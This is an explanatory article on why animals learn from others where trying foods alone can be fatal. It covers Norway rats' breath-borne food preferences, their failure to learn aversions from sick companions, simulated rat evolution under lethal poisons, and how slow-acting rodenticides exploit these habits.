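# Social learning as a substitute for dangerous individual exploration

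## Why trying things oneself can be fatal, and what others can reveal

Social learning is learning that depends on observing or meeting another individual, or on what that individual leaves behind, such as a scent mark. In individual exploration, an animal finds out what an option does by trying it. Fish, birds, rats, monkeys and people all do both. One long-standing explanation for why so many species learn socially is that it spares them some of the danger of exploring for themselves.

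An animal that has moved into new country meets several unfamiliar foods, one of which could be deadly. It can learn about them by trial and error. If a food makes it ill, it develops a learned aversion, a tendency to avoid that food. If a food is good, it develops a learned preference. But if the first mouthful kills the animal, it has no later choices for learning to improve. Death is the clearest example of a trap, a state from which no later action can recover.

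The risk of trying unfamiliar foods adds up quickly. If each food has probability q of being toxic, and eating a toxic food once kills with probability L (its lethality), then each new food kills with probability qL, and an animal that samples n of them survives with probability (1 − qL)^n. With q = 0.1 and ten foods, the chance of survival is about 90 percent for a weak poison (L = 0.1), 60 percent for a moderate one (L = 0.5) and 39 percent for a strong one (L = 0.9). The value q = 0.1 is an assumption that Noble, Todd and Tuci (2001) make for their simulated rats in *Explaining Social Learning of Food Preferences without Aversions*, and they concede that field data hardly constrain such choices.

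Many animals show neophobia, a reluctance to eat or approach anything unfamiliar. An animal that refuses every new food avoids the deadly ones, but it also never learns which ones are good, and it may starve when the old foods run out.

Artificial learners face the same problem. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical score for the result (the reward), and adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation, to collect more reward over time. To learn which actions bring reward, it has to try some whose results it does not yet know. *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning* (Taylor-Davies, 2026) models a small version of this problem with mushrooms. An agent gains one point for eating an edible species, loses one for eating a poisonous one, and gets nothing for discarding a mushroom. It can find out directly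 which kind it has only by eating it. Agents start with five points and die when their score drops below zero, so a beginner can survive only a few poisonous mushrooms in a row, while a real poison may kill the first time. Some designs let an AI agent ask a trusted mentor before it acts, based on a proof that unaided exploration cannot be made safe.

### What passes between animals

The individual that learns is usually called the observer, and the one it learns from is called the demonstrator. Despite the name, a demonstrator need not intend to teach and may just be eating.

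The simplest thing an observer can learn is where to go or what to handle. Heyes (1994), in *Social Learning in Animals*, describes a 1935 experiment in which two monkeys sat in adjacent cages with identical sets of objects. After one monkey chose an object, the other tended to choose the same type from its own set. Psychologists call this local enhancement when the demonstrator draws attention to the particular object it is using, and stimulus enhancement when the effect extends to everything of that type, though Heyes thinks the distinction is largely a historical accident. Boyd and Richerson (1996), in *Why Culture is Common, but Cultural Evolution is Rare*, give the example of a young monkey that follows its mother. Even if it never looks at what she eats, she leads it to places where some foods are common and others rare, so it may end up with much the same diet.

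Feeding where its mother feeds gives a young monkey little protection against poison. It still does all its own tasting, so its safety depends on what grows there. If a deadly berry grows next to her usual fruit tree, it is as dangerous to the young monkey as to an orphan.

In observational conditioning, an observer comes to fear or like something before touching it, by seeing another individual react to it. Laboratory monkeys, for example, come to fear snakes after watching a companion react fearfully to them. Fear is the best-known case, but Heyes argues that the category should cover attractive things too. She cites pigeons that were given a box of grain covered with white paper marked with a red spot. Birds pierced their own paper sooner if they had watched another pigeon pierce the spot and eat than if they had seen only the piercing or only the eating. Some associations form more easily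 than others, and an inborn readiness to learn an association is called preparedness.

Imitation means copying the action itself. In an experiment that Heyes counts among the few convincing cases in animals, budgerigars watched another bird lift the cover off a food dish with either its beak or its feet, and then tended to use the same body part. In principle, animals could learn a whole technique for handling something hazardous this way. The primatologist Richard Byrne has argued that gorillas do so when they learn to eat plants with physical and chemical defences, which requires elaborate sequences of handling that would be slow and painful to work out alone. He infers this from the difficulty of the task, not from an experiment. Boyd and Richerson report that controlled tests have usually failed to find imitation outside humans and songbirds, but add that researchers tend to accept it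 only once they have excluded every other explanation.

The kinds overlap in practice. A single act by a demonstrator can draw an observer to an object, frighten the observer and show it a movement. Field observations rarely separate these effects.

### When second-hand information is worth having

Boyd and Richerson set out the main theory in a 1985 book. First-hand information is more accurate than information from others, but acquiring it can have greater disadvantages. As these disadvantages increase, animals should rely more on information from others, a prediction called the costly information hypothesis. Laland (2004) includes among these disadvantages the time and energy used and the danger of learning about predators by meeting them.

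A model in Boyd and Richerson's 1996 paper shows what the claim rests on. Individuals can acquire a skill worth D in fitness. A lone learner succeeds with probability δ and pays a cost C_I for trying. A social learner looks at n members of the previous generation and, if any of them has the skill, acquires it at cost C_S; otherwise it has to learn alone. With probability γ the environment has changed and the old skill is useless. The mental equipment for social learning costs K. Social learning then does better than individual learning, whatever the mix of the two in the population, if

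(1 − (1 − δ)^n) × (1 − γ) × [D(1 − δ) + C_I − C_S] > K.

The first factor is the chance that at least one of the n individuals is skilled when all of them learned alone. The second is the chance that the skill still works. The bracket is the gain from learning the skill from others instead of alone, which grows with danger because a risk of dying in the attempt raises C_I. With the illustrative values δ = 0.5, n = 3, γ = 0.1, D = 1 and C_S = 0.1, raising C_I from 0.1 to 1 increases the left-hand side from about 0.39 to 1.10, so social learning can be worthwhile even when the equipment it requires is a much greater burden.

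When a skill is hard to learn alone (δ is small), the bracketed term in the model grows, but fewer individuals have the skill to pass on. This tension is not apparent from the verbal hypothesis. Taylor-Davies found a similar pattern in the mushroom simulations by limiting how many features of a mushroom the agents could perceive. Learning from others helped most at moderate limits, because agents that perceived very little had companions who also knew little, and agents that perceived nearly everything needed less help.

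Experiments broadly support the hypothesis. Laland cites starlings that used the successes and failures of other birds to judge a feeding patch only when sampling it themselves was difficult or took a lot of time or effort, and small monkeys that learned socially how to open difficult puzzle boxes but not easy ones. Human behavior fits the hypothesis less well. According to *Risk perception is unlikely to drive underuse of social information*, a 2026 paper, participants in controlled experiments consistently make too little use of what others have found. A wrong choice in the starling and monkey experiments wasted time or effort, so they don't show directly how animals behave when a wrong choice is fatal.

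Even where information is difficult or dangerous to get, copying anyone at any time is a poor rule. Copiers add no new information about the environment, so copying becomes less useful as more animals do it. Laland concluded that animals should copy selectively and listed strategies for doing so, using "copy" to mean any form of social learning.

Three of his strategies concern when to copy:

- when established behaviour is unproductive;
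- when asocial learning is costly, a rule that *Co-Evolution of Social Learning and Evolutionary Preparedness in Dangerous Environments*, a paper from 2016, shortens to "copy when costly";
- when uncertain, which covers an animal whose own information is missing, old or unreliable.

The other nine concern whom to copy: the majority, rare behaviour, successful individuals, anyone doing better than oneself, anyone if one's own returns are disappointing, good social learners, kin, "friends" and older individuals. Several of these make sense where food can kill. Older animals have survived eating what they eat, and kin are more likely to share the observer's surroundings and respond to a food in the same way. In red-winged blackbirds, whether an observer adopts a food preference depends on whether the demonstrator stays well or becomes sick.

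Conformist transmission is a stricter form of copying the majority, in which the observer adopts the majority's choice with a probability greater than the majority's share. If seven animals in ten eat the red fruit, a conformist newcomer picks it more than 70 percent of the time. Most of the animal evidence that Laland had in 2004 was weaker, showing only that a choice became more likely as more demonstrators made it.

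In *Social Learning Strategies*, Kendal, Boogert and colleagues later added a third heading, "what to copy", for preferences about the content or payoff of a behaviour. They also warn against looking for a single strategy in each species. In one study, a population of human adults showed nine strategies at once.

### What a survivor's meal is worth

How much should an observer conclude from seeing that another animal has eaten a food and lived? Bayes's rule gives the answer. Before anyone eats, the food is toxic with probability q. A safe food leaves every eater alive. A toxic one spares k independent eaters with probability (1 − L)^k. So after k meals that the eaters survived, the probability that the food is toxic is

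q(1 − L)^k / (q(1 − L)^k + 1 − q).

With q = 0.1 the results are:

| | L = 0.1 | L = 0.5 | L = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that an untested food kills | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.090 |
| Chance that the food is toxic, after one survivor | 0.091 | 0.053 | 0.011 |
| Chance that the food kills, after one survivor | 0.009 | 0.026 | 0.010 |
| Chance that the food is toxic, after five survivors | 0.062 | 0.0035 | 0.000001 |

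Seeing another individual eat a food and survive is stronger evidence that the food is safe when the poison is deadlier. If toxic foods rarely kill, a survivor is weak evidence, because it would probably have lived either way. If they nearly always kill, one survivor is nearly conclusive evidence that the food is safe, and seeing it cuts the observer's risk of death by about nine-tenths. Of the three poisons, the moderate one leaves the largest risk after a single survivor, because it kills fairly often but also spares enough eaters to make a toxic food look safe.

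All this assumes that the poison kills quickly. If an observer meets the eater in the hours before the poison acts, the fact that the eater is alive is no evidence of whether the food is poisonous, and the probability stays at 0.1. Noble and colleagues point out that makers of rat poison rely on this delay, because slow-acting bait gives other rats time to pick up a preference for it from an animal that is already dying. Whether natural toxins usually act this slowly on rats is unknown.

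The meals must also be independent. Five traces of one meal count as one meal, and five meals by a single animal with an unusual tolerance are much weaker evidence that the food is safe than five meals by five animals. A companion that has learned to prefer the food but has not yet eaten any adds no evidence.

A subtler problem is that observers don't hear from the animals that died. Suppose ten animals ate the food and the observer learns only that at least one is alive. With L = 0.9, the probability that the food is toxic is then about 0.067, compared with 0.011 if the observer had learned that a single randomly chosen eater survived. The probability is higher because at least one of ten animals will often survive even a very deadly food.

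### Survivors and witnesses

Survivors can show an observer what is safe, but to learn from others that something is dangerous, the observer has to see harm or the reaction to it. In a 1971 experiment that Heyes describes, rats avoided a candle after seeing another rat sniff the flame and get burned. Red-winged blackbirds avoid an unpalatable food after watching a single other bird react to it, and Noble and colleagues cite a similar ability in day-old chicks. The harm can be as slight as a missed reward. Heyes reports that when rhesus monkeys saw another monkey pick one of two objects and find no food under it, they tended to choose the other object.

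With food, this second source becomes less useful as the first improves. Suppose a toxic food either kills its eater at once or makes it visibly ill. The share of living eaters of a new food that are ill is then q(1 − L)/(1 − qL), the same formula as for one survivor. This is 9 percent at L = 0.1, 5 percent at L = 0.5 and 1 percent at L = 0.9. Where poisons are strong, an animal that meets its companions only after they have fed will hardly ever meet a sick one. It could still learn from a body beside the food, but only if it found the body and linked the death to the food.

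An observer can do without such warnings if it eats only what survivors have eaten, which is roughly what Norway rats do with the foods they smell on their companions' breath. This rule keeps an animal away from poison without identifying which foods are poisonous. However, the animal also avoids every food that nobody has tried, and at q = 0.1, nine in ten of those would have been good to eat.

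## Norway rats that eat what their companions have eaten

Norway rats, the brown rats that live in cities and on farms, share burrows and return from feeding to companions that may have fed somewhere else. In 1950 the German researcher Steiniger reported that poisoned bait stops controlling the rats in an area if it is left out there for long. According to Allen (1994), in *The Social Transmission of Food Preferences in Small Colonies of Norway Rats*, Steiniger based this claim on the observation that the offspring of rats that had survived the poison rejected the bait without any contact with it. Steiniger supposed that the adults deterred their young by marking the bait with urine.

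Galef and Clark (1971), in *Social factors in the poison avoidance and feeding behavior*, reproduced the effect in captivity. Adult wild rats had two palatable foods and learned to avoid one after it made them ill. Pups born in the colony ate none of the food that the adults avoided, and they kept refusing it after the experimenters moved them to a new enclosure without adults. Galef and Clark's explanation was that the pups followed the adults to a food, learned its taste and smell, and then stuck to it out of neophobia. Bennett Galef, a psychologist at McMaster University in Canada whose laboratory did much of the later work on the subject, used domesticated rats to check how pups find the food. *Social effects in the weaning of domestic rat pups* (1971) reports that the young go to where the adults are and start eating there, rather than imitating feeding adults.

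The pups refuse the bait without being warned about it, as they would refuse any food they had never eaten, even a harmless one. Galef and Clark saw the behaviour mainly as a way for newly weaned rats to find food. Galef, Pretty and Whiskin tested Steiniger's urine hypothesis in five experiments, reported in *Failure to find aversive marking of toxic foods by Norway rats* (2006). They found no evidence that rats mark a food they have learned to avoid in a way that makes others eat less of it.

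Rats do leave traces that make a food more attractive. Laland and Plotkin (1993), in *Social transmission of food preferences among Norway rats*, let four rats live for two days in an enclosure with one bowl of food, flavoured with either cinnamon or cocoa. The four left urine and droppings, mostly in the half with the bowl. A single newcomer then spent 24 hours there with both flavours. It ate these average amounts:

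| State of the enclosure | Cinnamon food eaten (g) | Cocoa food eaten (g) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 12.23 | 2.33 |
| Cinnamon eaters had just left | 19.21 | 0.96 |
| Cocoa eaters had just left | 5.89 | 9.25 |
| Cinnamon eaters had left 72 hours earlier | 11.58 | 2.00 |
| Cocoa eaters had left 72 hours earlier | 13.26 | 2.39 |

Fresh traces left by rats that had eaten cocoa food led a newcomer to eat four times as much cocoa food and half as much cinnamon food. After three days the traces had no detectable effect, which limits how long a rat can follow outdated information.

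Rats can also find food by following the trails of other rats. *Norway Rats' Communication About Foods and Feeding Sites* (Galef, 1995) describes an experiment in which a "leader" rat ran to one arm of a T-shaped maze and back. Almost 90 percent of the rats that came after it chose the same arm if the leader had found food there, but they chose at random if it had found none.

### Learning about a food from a companion's breath

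A rat that follows an adult or a trail still has to go to the food to learn about it. In 1983 Galef and Wigmore asked whether a rat could learn what to eat from a companion at home, far from any food. Their procedure became the standard one:

1. A demonstrator and an observer live together for two days on ordinary laboratory chow.
2. The experimenter moves the demonstrator behind a screen and gives it no food for 24 hours, so that it will eat when it has the chance.
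3. In another room, the demonstrator eats either cocoa-flavoured or cinnamon-flavoured food for 30 minutes.
4. It goes back to the observer for 15 minutes.
5. The experimenter takes the demonstrator away and gives the observer a weighed bowl of each food for 22 hours.

Observers ate a larger share of whichever food their demonstrator had eaten. Other laboratories have replicated the result, though not in every test. In *Effect of demonstrator reliability and recency of last demonstration*, Agee and Monfils (2018) repeated the procedure in Texas and found a clear preference after a 30-minute meeting. After a 15-minute meeting, the preference wasn't statistically significant, although seven of the ten observers took more than 60 percent of their food from the demonstrated flavour.

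Galef and Whiskin (2003), in *Socially transmitted food preferences can be used to study long-term memory*, found that a single 30-minute meeting with a demonstrator still affected a rat's food choices a month later. Such meetings can also overcome an inborn dislike. Rats normally avoid food containing cayenne pepper, and extra time alone with it didn't change that. But in experiments that Galef summarises, rats ate much more of the food over the following weeks if they had met demonstrators that had just eaten it, and some seemed to come to like it.

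### What a living rat adds to the smell of food

Rats pick up this information by smell. After a zinc-sulfate rinse temporarily removed their sense of smell, rats showed no preference for their demonstrator's food. People can detect the cue too, and volunteers who sniffed the breath of twelve rats could tell the cocoa eaters from the cinnamon eaters 85 to 90 percent of the time.

A demonstrator does more than make a new food smell familiar to a wary rat. Galef's group gave rats an extra half hour a day with one of two foods for five days and saw no effect on what the rats chose during the rest of the day. When the same rats then spent half an hour a day with a demonstrator, their choices shifted strongly, even though by then they had lived on both foods for a week.

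To find out what the companion contributes, the group put each observer in a cardboard bucket with a wire tube through its side. The tube held an anaesthetised rat with food powder on its face, and observers that met this rat came to prefer that food. A rat-sized roll of gauze and cotton with the same powder on it had no such effect. A dead rat had less effect than a living one, and so did a living rat with the powder on its rear end, which faced the observer. Something from the front of a living rat therefore strengthened the preference, and breath was the obvious candidate. Rats' breath, when analysed, proved to contain two sulfur compounds, carbonyl sulfide and carbon disulfide. Adding a few drops of water containing ten parts per million of carbon disulfide made the cotton roll as effective as an anaesthetised rat.

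Observers respond to a food odour together with carbon disulfide, which is evidence that an animal that touched the food is still breathing. This doesn't quite show that the animal ate the food and survived, because it may have got the powder on its whiskers without swallowing any, or the poison may not have acted yet. The signal is also easy to fake. When Galef and two colleagues put vials of dilute carbon disulfide at feeding stations on farms, three colonies of wild rats ate at least three times as much there as at stations without it. Galef hoped pest controllers could use the compound to make poisoned bait more attractive.

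Mice respond to the same combination, and researchers have traced the response to nose cells that carry a receptor called GC-D. These cells detect carbon disulfide, while ordinary smell cells detect the food. According to *The Grueneberg ganglion controls odor-driven food choices in mice under threat* (2020), a mouse has to detect both at once to acquire the preference. Kelliher and Munger (2015), in *Chemostimuli for guanylyl cyclase-D-expressing olfactory sensory neurons promote the acquisition of preferences*, report that GC-D cells also respond to uroguanylin, a gut peptide in urine and faeces. This would help explain why soiled feeding sites attract rodents.

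Kelliher and Munger then tested whether the preference holds when the food is poisonous. Mice sniffed a drop of salt water that smelled of cocoa or cinnamon, with or without uroguanylin. Three hours later they chose between foods of both flavours, each containing the rat poison warfarin at the strength of many commercial baits. Mice exposed to uroguanylin ate on average 1.62 grams of the matching food and 0.57 grams of the other, while mice not exposed to it ate 1.15 and 1.10 grams. Four days later the mice exposed to uroguanylin still took about three-quarters of their food from the matching flavour, although by then most showed signs of poisoning and ate less than a third as much as at first.

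In another test, the mice could choose on the second day between the warfarin food they had come to prefer and a new, unpoisoned ginger-flavoured food. They still took about three-quarters of their meal from the poisoned food, whereas mice that had never smelled the peptide ate about equal amounts of each. Because warfarin takes days to make a rodent ill, these mice had little chance to connect the food with its effects, and neither individual nor social learning protects against such a slow poison.

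### Observers that meet a sick demonstrator

Galef, Wigmore and Kennett (1983), in *A failure to find socially mediated taste aversion learning in Norway rats*, tested whether rats learn to avoid a new food when a companion that smells of it is obviously ill. Demonstrators ate an unfamiliar food and then received an injection of lithium chloride, a salt that makes rats ill, just before they met their observers. Although avoiding the food would have been safer, the observers did not learn to do so. In this and later experiments they came to prefer it, as they do after meeting a healthy demonstrator. The bucket experiments support the same conclusion, since the demonstrators there lay unconscious in a tube and still did not put observers off the food.

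Like Norway rats, house mice prefer a food that a companion has eaten even when the companion is ill. In *Social Influences on the Food Preferences of House Mice (Mus Musculus)*, Valsecchi and Galef (1989) gave half of their demonstrators lithium chloride, which causes illness, and the other half harmless salt water. Observers preferred the demonstrator's food in both cases, and by about the same amount.

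Copying sick companions is most dangerous when a poison is moderately deadly, because such poisons kill often but also leave many sick survivors to copy. If every survivor of a toxic food were visibly ill, a rat could escape this danger altogether by avoiding what sick companions had eaten.

Rats can learn from a companion's illness. Lavin, Freise and Coombes reported in 1980 that a rat that consumes something new and then spends time with a sick companion later avoids what it consumed, as if it had been ill itself. Psychologists call this the poisoned-partner effect. But in this case the rat has tasted the substance for itself. Rats don't seem to link a companion's illness with the smell of food on that companion's breath. Kelliher and Munger cite a similar interpretation by Jing and colleagues, who think that rats can detect whether a companion is healthy but don't use this to judge a novel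 food. Agee and Monfils point out that a rat can acquire the preference for a companion's food while under anaesthesia, so it may not need to notice the companion's behaviour at all.

Kuan and Colwill (1997), in *Demonstration of a socially transmitted taste-aversion in the rat*, did find that observers ate significantly less of a sick rat's food than of a healthy rat's. Each observer met both rats at once, one that had eaten cocoa food and one that had eaten cinnamon food, and the researchers measured what the observer ate over the next 22 hours. Galef and Whiskin (2000), in *Demonstration of a socially transmitted flavor aversion in rats?*, ran three versions of this experiment and found no effect in any of them. Observers ate as much cinnamon food when the cinnamon eater was sick as when it was healthy.

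Galef and Whiskin questioned only how general the original result was, and three failures don't prove that it was an accident. Even if the result is real, it is weak evidence of an aversion. Both foods came with a demonstrator, so the observers may have come to like both more than before, but the sick rat's food a little less than the other. An experiment would show an aversion only if observers ate less of the sick rat's food than rats that had met no demonstrator.

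Unlike rats, birds such as blackbirds and chicks learn food aversions from one another. Kelliher and Munger report that only birds have clearly shown this kind of learning, and that attempts to demonstrate it in rats, sheep and cattle have failed. A bird that watches another bird peck at something and recoil sees the food and the reaction together, whereas a rat in its burrow meets the eater some time after the meal. This may be part of the reason, but rats and birds differ in too many other ways to be sure. Galef thinks that the rats' system evolved to help them find safe, nutritious food, and later researchers have used simulations to study why natural selection might not have produced socially learned aversions as well.

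### Companions that outweigh a rat's own experience

In a 1986 experiment that Galef describes, rats ate a very palatable food and were then made ill with lithium chloride. Those left alone avoided the food the next time they had a choice, but those that met demonstrator rats that had just eaten it behaved as if they had never been ill.

Galef, McQuoid and Whiskin (1990), in *Further evidence that Norway rats do not socially transmit learned aversions*, found that even poisoned demonstrators substantially reduced an observer's aversion to the food they had eaten. This happened although both the observer's own experience and its companion's condition were evidence against the food.

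In a later experiment, companions weakened rats' learned aversion to a food without eliminating it. Galef and Whiskin (2008), in *‘Conformity’ in Norway rats?*, were responding to a claim that only chimpanzees and humans will disregard their own experience to copy others that are doing worse. Yong (2008), in *Rats succumb to peer pressure too*, reports that rats that had been ill after eating cinnamon pellets chose them about 5 percent of the time. After spending time with companions that had just eaten cinnamon, they chose them about a third of the time, while rats without such company kept their strong aversion.

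A rat's own aversions can be mistaken, so eating what a companion has eaten is less reckless than it looks. A rat that falls ill for an unrelated reason may blame the last new food it ate, and if it never eats that food again, it can't discover the mistake on its own. A companion that has eaten the food and survived is evidence that the illness had another cause. Galef makes this case in *Socially mediated attenuation of taste-aversion learning in Norway rats* (1989). In the experiments, many rats that met demonstrators before eating a new food and falling ill developed only a weak aversion to it or none. Galef suggests that in the wild this would keep young rats and new arrivals from acquiring "food phobias". Overriding an aversion is dangerous when the food really did cause the illness, which is the case that lithium chloride experiments simulate.

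There are limits to how far rats follow their companions. Galef and Whiskin, in *Limits on social influence on food choices of Norway rats* (1998), tested pairs of foods that differed in how good they tasted. Demonstrators raised observers' intake even of the less palatable food, but could not overcome every difference in taste. *Social modulation of decision-making*, a review that covers several species, notes that some rats resist more than others, even with the same initial preferences and social information. Galef, Dudley and Whiskin (2008), in *Social learning of food preferences in ‘dissatisfied’ and ‘uncertain’ Norway rats*, found that rats relied more on social learning when they were uncertain, as the strategy "copy when uncertain" predicts, and when their recent diet had been poor.

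Norway rats don't seem to keep track of which companions misled them. Agee and Monfils gave each of 24 observers two demonstrators with different foods, one after the other. Eighteen of the observers fell ill from lithium chloride after eating the food that one of their demonstrators had introduced. Later both demonstrators ate new foods and met the observer together. The observers showed no sign of trusting the misleading demonstrator less. They ate more of the new food from the demonstrator they had learned from more recently, whether or not its earlier food had been followed by illness. The groups were small and each misleading demonstrator had misled its observer only once, so a rat might still learn from repeated bad experiences.

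Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Oxytocin receptor signaling in the dorsal lateral septum*, studied how social information overrides a rodent's existing tastes. They used mice, which naturally prefer cocoa to cinnamon and thyme to cumin. After 15 minutes with a demonstrator that had eaten the less attractive flavour, the mice preferred that flavour. Cells in the lateral septum, a region closely connected to the hippocampus and to areas that control feeding, became more active when a mouse ate the demonstrator's food and less active when it ate the other. When these cells were silenced with a drug, the mice went back to their natural favourite without eating less overall. Blocking the effect of oxytocin, a hormone involved in social behaviour, in the upper part of the septum also prevented the learned preference.

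Females showed a stronger preference than males in these tests. In males, the preference was no longer significant after 24 hours, whereas it lasted a month in Galef and Whiskin's rats. *Sex‐dependent role of D2‐type dopamine receptors in the dorsal hippocampus* (2026) also reports a sex difference in the role that one type of dopamine receptor plays in social learning in mice.

### Which of two new foods to blame

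Smith (1993) reports that wild rats sample several unfamiliar foods without long pauses between them. A rat that then falls ill knows that something it ate was bad, but not which food. It could find out for itself by trying new foods one at a time and waiting a long while after each.

After falling ill, a rat can use what it has smelled on a companion to decide which food to avoid, without any warning from the companion. Galef showed this in two papers, from 1986 and 1987. An observer rat first met a demonstrator that had eaten one of two unfamiliar foods. The observer then ate both foods and received lithium chloride, which made it ill. Later, given a choice, it avoided the food that the demonstrator had not eaten.

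The inference is sound if the demonstrator was well. Suppose foods A and B are equally likely to be toxic, a toxic food makes an eater ill with probability s, and the demonstrator has eaten A and stayed healthy. The observer eats both and falls ill. If exactly one of the foods is toxic, the odds that it is B rather than A are 1 to (1 − s), which is ten to one when s = 0.9 and two to one when s = 0.5.

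This gives rats a learned aversion to a specific food, which the preference alone doesn't provide. But the observer must first eat the poison and survive, so the aversion protects it only at later meals. And because observers treat a sick companion's food much like a healthy companion's, they would presumably blame B even if their companion was visibly ill from A, and so avoid the harmless food and return to the poison.

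### How long a food tradition lasts

Steiniger's report implied that rats could keep avoiding a bait after the ones that had learned to avoid it by eating it had died. Allen tested this with colonies of four female rats that had been ill after eating food flavoured with either cayenne or wasabi. Each colony was put in a pen with bowls of both foods. Every 24 hours, Allen replaced one of the original rats with a rat that had never eaten either food. After four replacements, only newcomers remained. For the remaining four days of the experiment, they still ate more of the food that had not made the original rats ill.

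Video recordings from a second experiment showed that the last newcomer, which had never met an original colony member, spent no more time at the avoided bowl than the first, which had lived with three of them. The preference persisted when Allen moved the bowls each day, so the rats were not just going to a familiar spot. Still, the newcomers ate some of the food that had made the original rats ill. This would leave them at risk from a bait that kills in one meal, and it falls short of the complete refusal that Steiniger described and that Galef and Clark saw in pups.

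Food traditions last longer when they match rats' existing preferences. Laland and Plotkin passed a preference along chains of eight rats, each of which spent 24 hours in the enclosure soiled by the previous rat. A preference for cinnamon, which rats also favoured in a clean enclosure, persisted to the end of the chain, but a preference for cocoa faded within 72 hours, about when the original marks lose their effect. The cocoa preference became more stable when the rats could also smell the food on each other's breath.

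Galef and Whiskin (1997), in *Effects of social and asocial learning on longevity of food-preference traditions*, found that a colony's food preference became less stable when its members could learn for themselves to eat another food. A naive rat took longer to acquire a different preference if it had joined a colony with an established one. However, rats that forage in pairs combine their own preferences with what they learn from each other, so a preference learned from one companion can change or disappear when the rat feeds with another.

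If the alternative food is harmless, losing the tradition gives the colony a wider diet. If it is still poisoned, a rat that samples it takes the same risk the first rats took, because the newcomers learned only what to eat, not why the others had stopped eating the rest.

Nearly all of these experiments used laboratory rats in small enclosures. *Experimental evidence for social learning in semi-natural, wild-type Norway rats* (2025) describes colonies in more natural conditions, where the rats had to learn to work a seesaw to get food. They tended to learn sooner when more of their companions already knew how, though the evidence only partly matched the researchers' predictions. In colonies without an experienced rat, one rat apparently had to work it out by trial and error before the others could learn from it.

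## Simulated animals that face lethal options

Norway rats come to prefer a companion's food even when the companion is ill, although they can apparently tell sick rats from healthy ones. Noble and colleagues asked whether natural selection could produce this behavior. They let a population of simulated rats evolve for 25,000 days, or more than 80 generations, and varied how lethal the toxic foods were between runs.

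### Rats with four genes

Up to 500 rats live in 25 nests and forage at 50 sites. Ten types of food are available at any time, and one type in ten is toxic. Every 16 days a new type replaces an old one, so the rats never run out of unfamiliar foods. Each rat inherits four genes from a single parent:

- E is the probability that the rat eats an unfamiliar food when it finds one.
- S determines whether it smells the breath of its nest-mates.
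- P is the proportion of nest-mates that it smells.
- D determines whether it takes account of a nest-mate's health when it smells an unfamiliar food.

A rat that eats a toxic food dies at once with a probability equal to the food's lethality. If it survives, it develops an aversion to the food, goes home and looks sick during one round of contact with its nest-mates. A nest-mate without the D gene develops a preference for any unfamiliar food it smells. One with the D gene develops an aversion if the eater looks sick and a preference if it looks healthy, but misjudges the eater's health 5 percent of the time. Smelling and discriminating each use a fifth as much energy as staying alive. Rats that eat well reproduce, and their young inherit their genes with occasional mutations.

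Three kinds of rat evolved, depending on the lethality:

| Lethality | Behaviour that evolved |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.3 | Rats ate almost every new food and did not smell each other's breath |
| Around 0.4 | Rats ate far fewer new foods, smelled about 11 nest-mates a day, and learned both preferences and aversions from them |
| Above about 0.55 | Rats hardly ever tried a new food unprompted, and learned only preferences from their nest-mates |

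The change from individual to social learning was abrupt. Just before it, poison caused about 80 percent of all deaths. The rats that evolved at high lethality behaved like real Norway rats and limited their contacts, at some lethality levels to as few as two nest-mates a day. A rat that can't tell which nest-mates are sick risks picking up a preference for poison at every meeting. It therefore does better with fewer meetings, unless poisons are so deadly that it is very unlikely to meet a poisoned companion.

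### Too few sick rats to learn from

When toxic foods never killed, about 13 in 1,000 rats returning from foraging were sick. At a lethality of 0.4, 3.3 in 1,000 were sick, and at 1.0 none were. Deaths alone would have reduced the rate from 13 to about 8 in 1,000 at a lethality of 0.4. Most of the remaining drop presumably came from the rats' caution, since they were eating fewer toxic foods.

Noble and colleagues suspected that the D gene disappeared at high lethality because sick rats had become too rare to be worth noticing. To test this, they had the program add a rat whenever fewer than 3.3 per 1,000 were sick. The program made the new rat sick with a randomly chosen toxic food and put it in a random nest with one day to live. The D gene then remained common even when every toxic food was fatal.

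Errors in judging health also make discrimination less useful. Among 1,000 returning rats of which 3.3 are sick, an observer that errs 5 percent of the time would recognise about three sick rats and mistake about 50 healthy ones for sick. Most of those mistakes are harmless because the observer already knows the food, but the others make it reject something good to eat. When the program prevented these false rejections, the D gene spread over a somewhat wider range of lethality, though adding sick rats had a larger effect.

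The upper threshold of 0.55 is less certain than the general pattern. Without the energy costs, the simulated rats kept discriminating at much higher lethality. Between 0.6 and 0.8, selection removed the D gene only if both energy costs and both kinds of error (about a companion's health and about the identity of a food) were present, and nobody knows how large these costs and errors are in real rats. If the general pattern holds, blackbirds and chickens, which learn aversions from each other, should hold more aversions than Norway rats and pay attention to a larger share of their companions. Biologists could test this prediction without measuring any poisons.

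### Poisons that act slowly

In the basic simulation, a fatally poisoned rat never gets home. Noble and colleagues tried three alternatives:

1. Fatally poisoned rats returned to the nest and looked sick before they died. Selection then favoured discrimination even at the highest lethality.
2. Sickness began after a random delay and lasted for a random time, each about a day on average. Discrimination was again generally worth having.
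3. Sickness began after a random delay, but rats with a fatal dose died without a period of sickness. Discrimination did even worse than in the basic simulation, because these rats looked healthy for as long as they were in the nest.

Noble and colleagues acknowledge that the explanation for real rats fails if rats killed by natural toxins usually get home and are visibly ill there before they die.

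Makers of rat poison have learned to use the delay, as *Forty Five Years of Anticoagulant Rodenticides* (Hadler and Buckle, 1992) describes from the manufacturers' side. A rat usually eats only a little of a new food at first. The older poisons made it feel ill soon afterwards, so a rat that survived its first taste learned to avoid the bait, or became "bait shy". Pest controllers therefore had to put out harmless bait for several days before adding the poison. Anticoagulants, which came into use around 1950, stop the liver from recycling the vitamin K it needs to make blood-clotting proteins. The rat has no symptoms until its existing supply of these proteins runs down, and by then it doesn't connect its symptoms with the bait. According to UF/IFAS, the University of Florida's agricultural institute, death typically comes between four days and two weeks after a rodent starts eating the bait.

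Hadler and Buckle present the delay before illness as a way to defeat individual learning, but it should defeat social learning too. The first anticoagulants worked best in small daily doses, about five for warfarin, so a rat could pass on a preference for the bait for several days before it looked ill.

Rats still have some defences against poisons that act slowly. Armour and Barnett, in *The action of dicoumarol on laboratory and wild rats*, tested an early anticoagulant in the hope that it would not cause bait shyness. At an isolated refuse tip, seven weeks of baiting killed about three-quarters of the rats, but another 14 weeks with the poison in a different food reduced the remaining population by less than a fifth. In the laboratory, 16 wild rats ate poisoned sugared flour for three or four days. When later offered a choice between plain flour and unpoisoned sugared flour, two decisively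 avoided the sugared flour and four more did so after a few days. The poison also tasted bad to rats, which may explain part of its failure in the field.

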